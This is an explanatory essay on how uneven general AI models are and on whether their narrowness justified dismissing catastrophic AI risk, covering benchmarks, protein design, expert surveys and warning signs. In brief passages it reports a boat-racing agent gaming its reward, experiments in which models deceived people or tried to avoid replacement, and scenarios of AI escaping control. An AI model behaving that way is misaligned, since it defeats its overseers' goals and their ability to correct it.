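TRM makes 336 passes through its network, so a very small set of weights can do a long calculation. It can revise its whole answer in every round. A language model that reasons in text also takes many steps, but it cannot change a token after writing it, and one wrong token can spoil the answer.

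TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzles, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Most general models of the time scored lower, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. But xAI's Grok 4 had already reached about 16% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that TRM's paper won first place in the 2025 paper awards.

TRM was narrow in the same way as DQN. The method worked on several kinds of puzzle, but each needed its own training. The best design also varied from puzzle to puzzle. A TRM trained on 1,000 hard Sudokus solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put in self-attention, the component that lets a Transformer handle texts of any length, the score fell to 74.7%. A Sudoku always has 81 cells, so the extra flexibility was irrelevant equipment in Littman's sense. Doubling the number of layers, while halving the number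 of scratchpad updates to keep the length of the calculation about the same, also lowered the score from 87.4% to 79.5%.

The best general models now score above 95% on both versions of the ARC puzzles, far ahead of TRM. TRM remains far cheaper to run, and its results show that good performance on such puzzles doesn't require broad knowledge. Those results provide little evidence about whether a broad system can learn to solve the puzzles as well.

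### Proteins designed by GPT-6

In protein design, general models have recently come close to specialised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the models can design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary computer code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to make.

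A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their target, more than half of those to IL-17A. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is loose, because a different laboratory did the earlier tests and only three of the five targets were the same. GPT-6.2's use of specialised models does not by itself make the comparison unfair, because RFdiffusion also designs only the shape and relies on other programs for the sequence and the screening. GPT-6.2 therefore replaced one specialised program in a chain of several.

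The models came closer to working alone on a smaller task. They rewrote the sequences of the binding loops in six antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) still bound their target.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialists on computer tests.

| Task | OpenAI model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Design a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
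| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The model behind the first row is not public, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that test. oaoage notes that the models may have memorised material from some of the benchmarks. Memorisation is less of a risk in a laboratory test, because the designed proteins are new.

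Some general models also seem to have learned about proteins directly from sequences. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), Tu and Chen had models predict the next amino acid in proteins from little-studied families. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted real sequences much better than shuffled ones, and about as well as models trained only on proteins. Published descriptions could hardly have helped, since nobody knows what these proteins do, but the sequences themselves may have been in the training data.

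OpenAI's experiment did not include the comparison needed to show that general models have closed the gap in protein design. For the same new targets, a laboratory would have to make equal numbers of proteins designed by a general model that does every step itself and by the best chain of specialised programs.

### Calling or building the specialist

A general model doesn't have to match Stockfish at chess if it can run Stockfish, because the user still gets the specialised system's accuracy and speed. It can also write a program for a task it does poorly itself. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model excelled at running protein-design procedures and at reproducing biological AI tools that other researchers had published.

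A general model that calls on specialised systems works well for anyone who only wants the forecast or the chess move. It also means that a specialist's win is weak evidence that general systems will be of little use. But it doesn't show that one set of weights can do everything, because Stockfish still works out the chess move. The arrangement resembles Drexler's separate services, with a general model choosing among them.

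A general model can also build a specialised system only if suitable data or an exact simulator exists. A program can generate unlimited chess games, but AlphaFold's developers relied on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and programming skill could not have replaced those measurements.

Developers of general models have also built specialised ones. In 2025 OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, a small model that it trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function. The following year, general models took on similar work without a separate specialised product, much as the general model o3 had overtaken the specialised o1-ioi in programming. General models have been catching up with specialists on tasks limited by knowledge or reasoning. They have made less headway on tasks that require searching millions of positions or writing millions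 of numbers, where running a specialised program is cheaper.

### Consultants at the jagged frontier

The first evidence that general models are uneven came from people using them at work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, reported an experiment that randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

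About half the consultants did 18 connected tasks around inventing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands to back. The spreadsheet suggested a wrong answer, but the interview notes held a clue that corrected it. About 84% of consultants chose correctly without AI, compared with 60% to 70% of those using it. The AI users also wrote more persuasive arguments, even when their advice was wrong.

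The researchers described the limit of the model's ability as a jagged line, because it could do some tasks but not others that people find similarly difficult. They had picked the brand problem because GPT-4 got it wrong, so the experiment can't show how often such failures would occur in a consultant's work. It does show that skilled people could not tell which tasks the model could handle. GPT-4 is long out of date, but BCG still advises chief executives to plan for the line to become more jagged as models grow.

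By April 2025 Mollick was asking whether an uneven system could still count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). He suggested that o3 and Gemini 2.5 were a "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but unreliable enough that an expert often had to work out where to trust them (quoted in Willison, 2025).

How jagged a model's abilities look depends on what it is compared with. A person who can fold a shirt but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers would look uneven by a computer's standard. The human standard still matters in practice because employers design jobs around the mix of abilities people have.

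### Ten abilities scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure an AI's whole profile of abilities. It defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities came from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, for a total of 100, and physical skills do not count. Marcus, one of the sceptics of the 2010s, was a co-author.

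| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the ten scores did not become more even, and their standard deviation rose slightly, from 2.7 points to 3.1. Mathematics and reasoning improved greatly, while three abilities, two of them involving long-term memory, did not improve. The zero for storing memories reflects the fixed weights that prompted the debate over continual learning.

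How much a zero on one ability matters depends on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to giving every ability equal weight. A system that scored 90% for speed and zero for memory would still get 9 points for speed, though a system that retains nothing between sessions may not be generally intelligent. Reynolds also thought that long prompts and external notes only imitate lasting memory.

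*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly treats general intelligence as adequacy in every ability at once. One way to express this is to score each ability s from 0 to 1 and combine them as

(average of sᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 57%. Smaller values of p penalise weak abilities more. At p = ½ GPT-5 gets 49%, and as p approaches 0 its score falls to zero because it lacks one ability. Which score is most useful depends on whether an employer can work around the model's weaknesses. If notes can make up for its poor memory, the 57% average is the relevant score, and if not, the score near p = 0 is.

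These scores are for a model from August 2025, and much stronger models have replaced it. Running the same ten tests on the newer models would show whether the profile is becoming more even, which would require the lowest scores to rise faster than the average.

### One factor behind most benchmark scores

If general models are so uneven, it is surprising how well a model's score on one benchmark predicts its score on another. David Ilić measured this in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), using 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. He used factor analysis, the method psychologists use to study human intelligence. It describes a model's score on test j, measured from the average in standard deviations, as

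zⱼ = λⱼ·g + eⱼ,

where g is a single number for the model, λⱼ is how strongly test j depends on it, and eⱼ is whatever is left over. One factor accounted for 85% of the variation between models. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50%.

Later studies found a similar pattern, with some qualifications. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one component explained about 80% of the variation among public models, and three explained about 97%. Ryan Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023 and thought three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) fitted better than one.

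This counts against a strong form of the narrowness view. If each skill had to be built separately, a model's score in law would be a poor predictor of its score in physics. However, the correlation could have causes other than a shared ability. A developer with more computing power and better data usually improves all of a model's skills together, and many of the models on Ilić's leaderboard were fine-tuned from the same few base models.

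A large general factor can also exist when models are very uneven across tasks, because it describes differences between models, not how well any of them performs. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 on folding laundry. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation, yet even the best model almost always fails to fold laundry. A test on which every model scores zero, like the one for storing memories, adds nothing to the analysis.

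The variation that g doesn't explain can matter as well. If g explains 85% of the variance on a test, the rest still has a standard deviation of √0.15, or about 0.39, times that of the models' scores, which is enough to change the order of two similar models. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found in 2025 that the largest pattern left after general capability distinguished models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because it was so typical of Anthropic's models. Tu and Chen's protein test is a sharper example, as they found little or no knowledge of the sequences in the models they tried from other companies.

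### Tasks without an answer key

Most benchmarks also have answers that someone can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on such tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

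Checking helps a model twice. During training, it supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, as the score did for DQN. During use, it lets a system try many times and keep what works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts with probability 99.5%. A system can achieve that success rate if a program can recognise the correct solution. But if the task is to write a research plan, and nothing can distinguish a good plan from a plausible bad one, the system has to pick an attempt at random and its success rate stays at 10%. Kurenkov's list of what made Go easy included a clear score, which seems to have remained a useful guide to where AI does well after most of the other properties stopped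 being one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam found a related gap between benchmark-based estimates of ability and figures for real work inside two AI companies. He compared them on a common measure, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a person. At 80% success, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

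Part of this gap may come from the estimates themselves. Nobody measured the longer tasks directly. The estimates convert a model's score on a general capability index into a task length, which assumes that one number is enough to predict performance on messy work, and Naam's figures are evidence against that assumption. He also reports that OpenAI's internal task length grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than the forecasts implied, so the gap between performance on real work and the benchmark-based estimates widened.

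It is uncertain how long open-ended work will stay difficult for agents. Narayanan wrote in a separate note that the agents' research showed limits in creativity and judgement, but that developers might overcome these in the near future. His group plans to repeat its tests regularly with newer models. The tests would be most informative if they mixed papers by agents and by people, hid from reviewers which were which, and included topics with no automatic way to score the result. If the agents' acceptance rate approached the human one, the gap would be closing on the kind of task where it now seems widest, something that higher scores on tests with an answer key would not show.

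## Was narrowness a good reason to dismiss the danger of advanced AI?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more capable than people might escape human control, with catastrophic results. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking soon gave similar warnings. Many AI researchers replied that their programs could each do only one thing, so nobody needed to worry about such machines yet.

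### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this reply in February 2015. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. Ng thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He pointed out that translation programs had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. He repeated the comparison with Mars on 9 March 2016, the day AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

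Etzioni had a different reason for dismissing the danger. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". This was a fair point about the systems of the time. AlphaGo, for example, could look many moves ahead but had no goals outside the game. The point is less reassuring now that developers build agents to pursue goals over many steps.

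Two official reports addressed the argument in the autumn of 2016. One was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a panel of 17 researchers for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100). It found, as quoted by GeekWire, that "no machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent have been developed", and that none were likely in the near future.

The White House published its own report in October. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, reprinted long extracts from it. In the report, a government committee wrote that a "broad chasm" separated narrow from general AI, that general AI was at least decades away, and that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The committee also made an argument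 that didn't depend on narrowness. It said the best way to prepare for long-term dangers was to work on existing security and safety problems, which was worth doing anyway, and it recommended some research on longer-term capabilities.

### Etzioni's survey

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent its fellows an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016. Its only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 193 fellows, 80 replied.

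| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September as "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two answers and said that 92.5% of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. One fellow, quoted by BioEdge, argued from narrowness that researchers could write "single-purpose programs" that rival people, but that the world does not come divided into single problems.

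Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied in November 2016 with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. The same data could have produced the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

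Müller and Bostrom did ask about consequences in their survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the leading researchers who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. However, only 29 of the 100 people in that group replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

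Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but did not withdraw his conclusion. The fellows' predictions about timing have done well so far. The first ten years ended in March 2026, and although AI systems now surpass experts in some fields, none is much smarter than the best people in practically every field.

### What the argument leaves unstated

"Today's systems are narrow" does not by itself lead to "superintelligence is not worth worrying about". The argument also needs three premises:

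1. General AI is a long way off.
2. People will be able to see it coming.
3. There will be enough time to prepare after they see it.

Barack Obama assumed all three in an interview with Wired that MIRI quotes. He said that if general intelligence was three or five decades away, later generations could "see it coming and figure it out".

The first premise gets most of the attention, but the case for waiting depends more on the other two. Suppose a clear warning comes W years before general AI arrives, people take R years to agree that the warning is real, and making the technology safe takes P years of work. Waiting for the warning is safe only if

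W ≥ R + P.

This condition does not depend on how far away general AI is. Even if it is 50 years away, a warning that comes 5 years before it arrives, followed by 2 years of argument, would leave only 3 years for work that needs 10.

Dafoe and Russell made the same point without using algebra. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, and they asked whether anyone would ignore a catastrophic risk just because it was more than 25 years away. Two years earlier, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two researchers had written that they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted to start safety research early because they thought it would take several decades.

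Dafoe and Russell also questioned the first premise. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This shows that experts can be badly wrong about their own field, but not how often. Physicists have also expected fusion power for decades without getting it.

### No fire alarm

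Yudkowsky argued against the second premise in the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone who hears it knows that it is socially acceptable to act. In a 1968 experiment, students completed a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did so when two actors beside them ignored it. Yudkowsky expected that signs of general AI, like the smoke, would always be open to dispute, and that nobody would want to look foolish by reacting first.

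Yudkowsky added that a technology two years away can seem as distant to most experts as one fifty years away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. At a conference, Yudkowsky had asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, someone suggested a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. Another answer was a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which require a program to use common sense to work out what a word such as "it" refers to in a sentence.

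The dishes were a good choice, since robots still have difficulty with them. Researchers at Etzioni's institute reported about 90% accuracy on Winograd schemas by the end of 2019, shortly after the two years were up. A few months later, Etzioni used a question of this kind to show how far AI still had to go.

Yudkowsky may have been too pessimistic about whether people would agree to act. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Asterisk's *Why Worry?* describes a cover story in Time and a British prime minister speaking of "existential risk", but also a backlash from people who saw only hype. The statement made it respectable to voice the worry, as a fire alarm would, but it did not produce agreement on how to respond.

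### Limited attention and nearer harms

The critics' better argument was that attention is limited. In a Quora answer that HuffPost republished, Ng wrote that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", when job losses were the real problem. He went further in a talk to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), saying that hype about evil AI was being used to cover up the threat to jobs. Etzioni worried about biased programs in criminal sentencing and credit scoring, and about forged audio and video.

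These harms were real, and the argument would have some force even if general AI were close. But neither Ng nor Etzioni showed that concern about superintelligence was taking much money or attention away from work on them. The White House, for example, had just decided that this concern should have little effect on policy.

Ng's claim that nobody could work on the problem productively is right only if early research is worth almost nothing. In the example above, if a year of research before the warning were worth only a fifth of a year after it, 45 years of early work would contribute the equivalent of 9 years. The 5 years after the warning would bring the total to 14, more than the 10 required.

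Some safety research on narrow systems turned out to be quite useful for much more general ones. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people repeatedly choose the better of two short video clips. They were trying to get AI systems to pursue goals that people can't easily write down. OpenAI later used the same approach to train InstructGPT, and it became a standard part of making language models follow instructions. The method has not solved the problem of controlling a system smarter than its users, and it made the models more commercially attractive, which may have sped up their development.

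### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020, Etzioni tried to make the second premise testable. *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* named four warning signs, which it called "canaries" after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Any one of them would mean that general AI was closer than people thought. Etzioni told Stanford HAI in *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) that he had grown tired of speculation on both sides and wanted to make the debate more empirical.

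**Choosing what to learn.** Etzioni's first canary, or warning sign, was a program that could formulate its own learning problems. He compared machine learning to feeding baby penguins, because people choose the problem, collect and label the data, and define success, leaving only the last step to the machine. This warning sign has partly appeared, since AI systems now do much of that human work inside AI companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But people still set the overall direction, and expert reviewers rejected the open-ended research that Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry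 out.

Etzioni required "human-level driving", including in unusual situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. Waymo's driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

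Waymo's cars do worse in unusual situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm, and too few people were available to answer. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes junctions blocked by waiting cars and notes that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Whether this canary has collapsed depends on how one weighs average safety against independence from human help.

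Driving may also be a poor indicator of general AI. Waymo's software is specialised, so it could match human drivers without being able to do anything else, while a more general system might never learn to drive.

An AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. In a 2025 Microsoft test on 304 difficult published cases, an AI system that could ask questions and order tests correctly diagnosed about 85%. Practising doctors correctly diagnosed 20%, though they could not use reference books or ask colleagues. Regulators have allowed AI to do much less. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a company's AI may prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients,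 reviews those for the next 400 afterwards and then checks a weekly sample. This covers only a small part of a doctor's work, although the limits reflect caution and law as well as ability.

Etzioni had told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that a trophy didn't fit in his bag because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa didn't know. He wrote that a substantive conversation on a rich topic would be the fourth canary. Less than three years later, in November 2022, ChatGPT appeared and could hold such conversations. Etzioni had also told Stanford HAI that his test of human-level conversation would start with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on reading and writing and 700 on mathematics.

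One canary has therefore clearly collapsed, and each of the others has collapsed in some respects. This progress was closer to Yudkowsky's smoke than to an alarm, because it came gradually and there was never a point when everyone agreed that a canary had fallen. In October 2020, Etzioni himself called the excitement over GPT-3 "déjà vu all over again", comparing it with a program from the 1950s that proved theorems in logic.

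The White House committee had collected a similar list from researchers in 2016. The researchers suggested that general AI might be approaching if one method could do work that had needed several, if learning transferred widely from one application to another, or if a robot could do the full range of housework. The first two have largely happened, but the third has not.

The third premise was the weakest part of Etzioni's article. He wrote that after a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do, but he didn't estimate how long either would take. A reply on the LessWrong forum pointed out that reaching several of the canaries would take so much general ability that human-level AI could follow soon after. It compared his advice to cutting the budget for disease control until an epidemic starts.

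Etzioni chose the canaries by his own judgement. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more systematic method, in which experts map how advances depend on one another. An advance that many others depend on makes a good canary because it should come early. A skilled AI doctor would make a poor one because it would need most of the other advances first.

### Who changed their minds

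Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, changed their minds after ChatGPT. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He was particularly struck that identical copies of a network can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging weights, which human brains can't do. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Hinton still thinks superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

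Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or centuries away, might come within years or a few decades. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory trying to build AI that gives reliable predictions but has no goals of its own. He cited experiments in which leading models had deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced.

In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), another AI researcher explained why so few experts had spoken up before. He had assumed they had good reasons not to worry, but after ten years in the field he thought the main reasons were historical. Earlier waves of hype had ended in disappointment, so researchers focused on specific tasks such as driving and stopped asking what would happen if they built human-level AI.

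Others did not change their minds, for different reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites LeCun as believing that the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. He thinks language models are a dead end because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan well, and he left Meta in late 2025 to build a different kind of system. This argument is about when advanced AI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous. On the danger itself, he argues that engineers will be able to give later systems goals and limits that the systems can't override, and will make them safe by gradual improvement, as happened with jet engines.

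Marcus still doubts that larger language models will lead to general intelligence, because he considers them unreliable on unfamiliar problems. But he signed an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models, and he urged the US Senate to regulate AI. He thinks an unreliable system can do serious damage if enough people depend on it or misuse it.

### Brooks's scorecard

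Brooks has kept the most careful public record of the sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Some predictions give a year by which something will happen, and others give a year before which it won't. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048.

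In 2018 Brooks predicted that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on a "next big thing" after deep learning. He counts language models as that thing, although they are a form of deep learning, and admits that he had no idea what it would be. By mid-2026 he had judged all his predictions dated before 2030, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and concluded that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

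His scoring favours caution, because a prediction that something won't happen before 2028 counts as correct even if it never happens. Most of the predictions are about cars, robots and rockets, which companies have to build, test and get approved. The record is good evidence that such machines spread more slowly than their makers promise, but much weaker evidence about software that can reach millions of people within weeks.

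Brooks now objects that language models produce something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using Apple software functions that did not exist. He expects useful products to come from surrounding the models with mechanisms that restrict what they can say and do, and writes that they can't simply be "released into the wild". He is worried about errors, not about a machine taking over, but he too now thinks developers need to control these systems.

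### Wrong about timing, wrong about danger

Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years looks like a serious mistake. He wrote that AI in the mid-2010s was limited by its need for labelled data, that learning without labels might remove this limit, and that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. He therefore had little reason to be confident that it was centuries away. He had described the limit quite accurately, since GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text only a few years later.

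The White House committee's estimate of "at least decades" was more reasonable and may still prove correct, since the committee defined general AI as matching a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. But it also cited a survey in which half of the researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, then 24 years away. That is not much time if the necessary safety research takes several decades.

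Someone who misjudges when general AI will arrive can still be right about how dangerous it is. LeCun holds that it will be easy to control and Bostrom that it will not, and either could be right whether it arrives next year or in a century. The danger depends on whether developers can give a very capable system the goals they intend, and can stop it if they fail. Dafoe and Russell saw the main risk in a machine, not necessarily conscious or malicious, that pursues badly specified goals more cleverly than the people who set them.

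Narrow systems could already pursue the wrong goal. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race, but they rewarded it for points. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but scored about 20% more than human players. The agent was harmless because it could do nothing outside the game. Making it more general would have removed that protection without correcting its goal.
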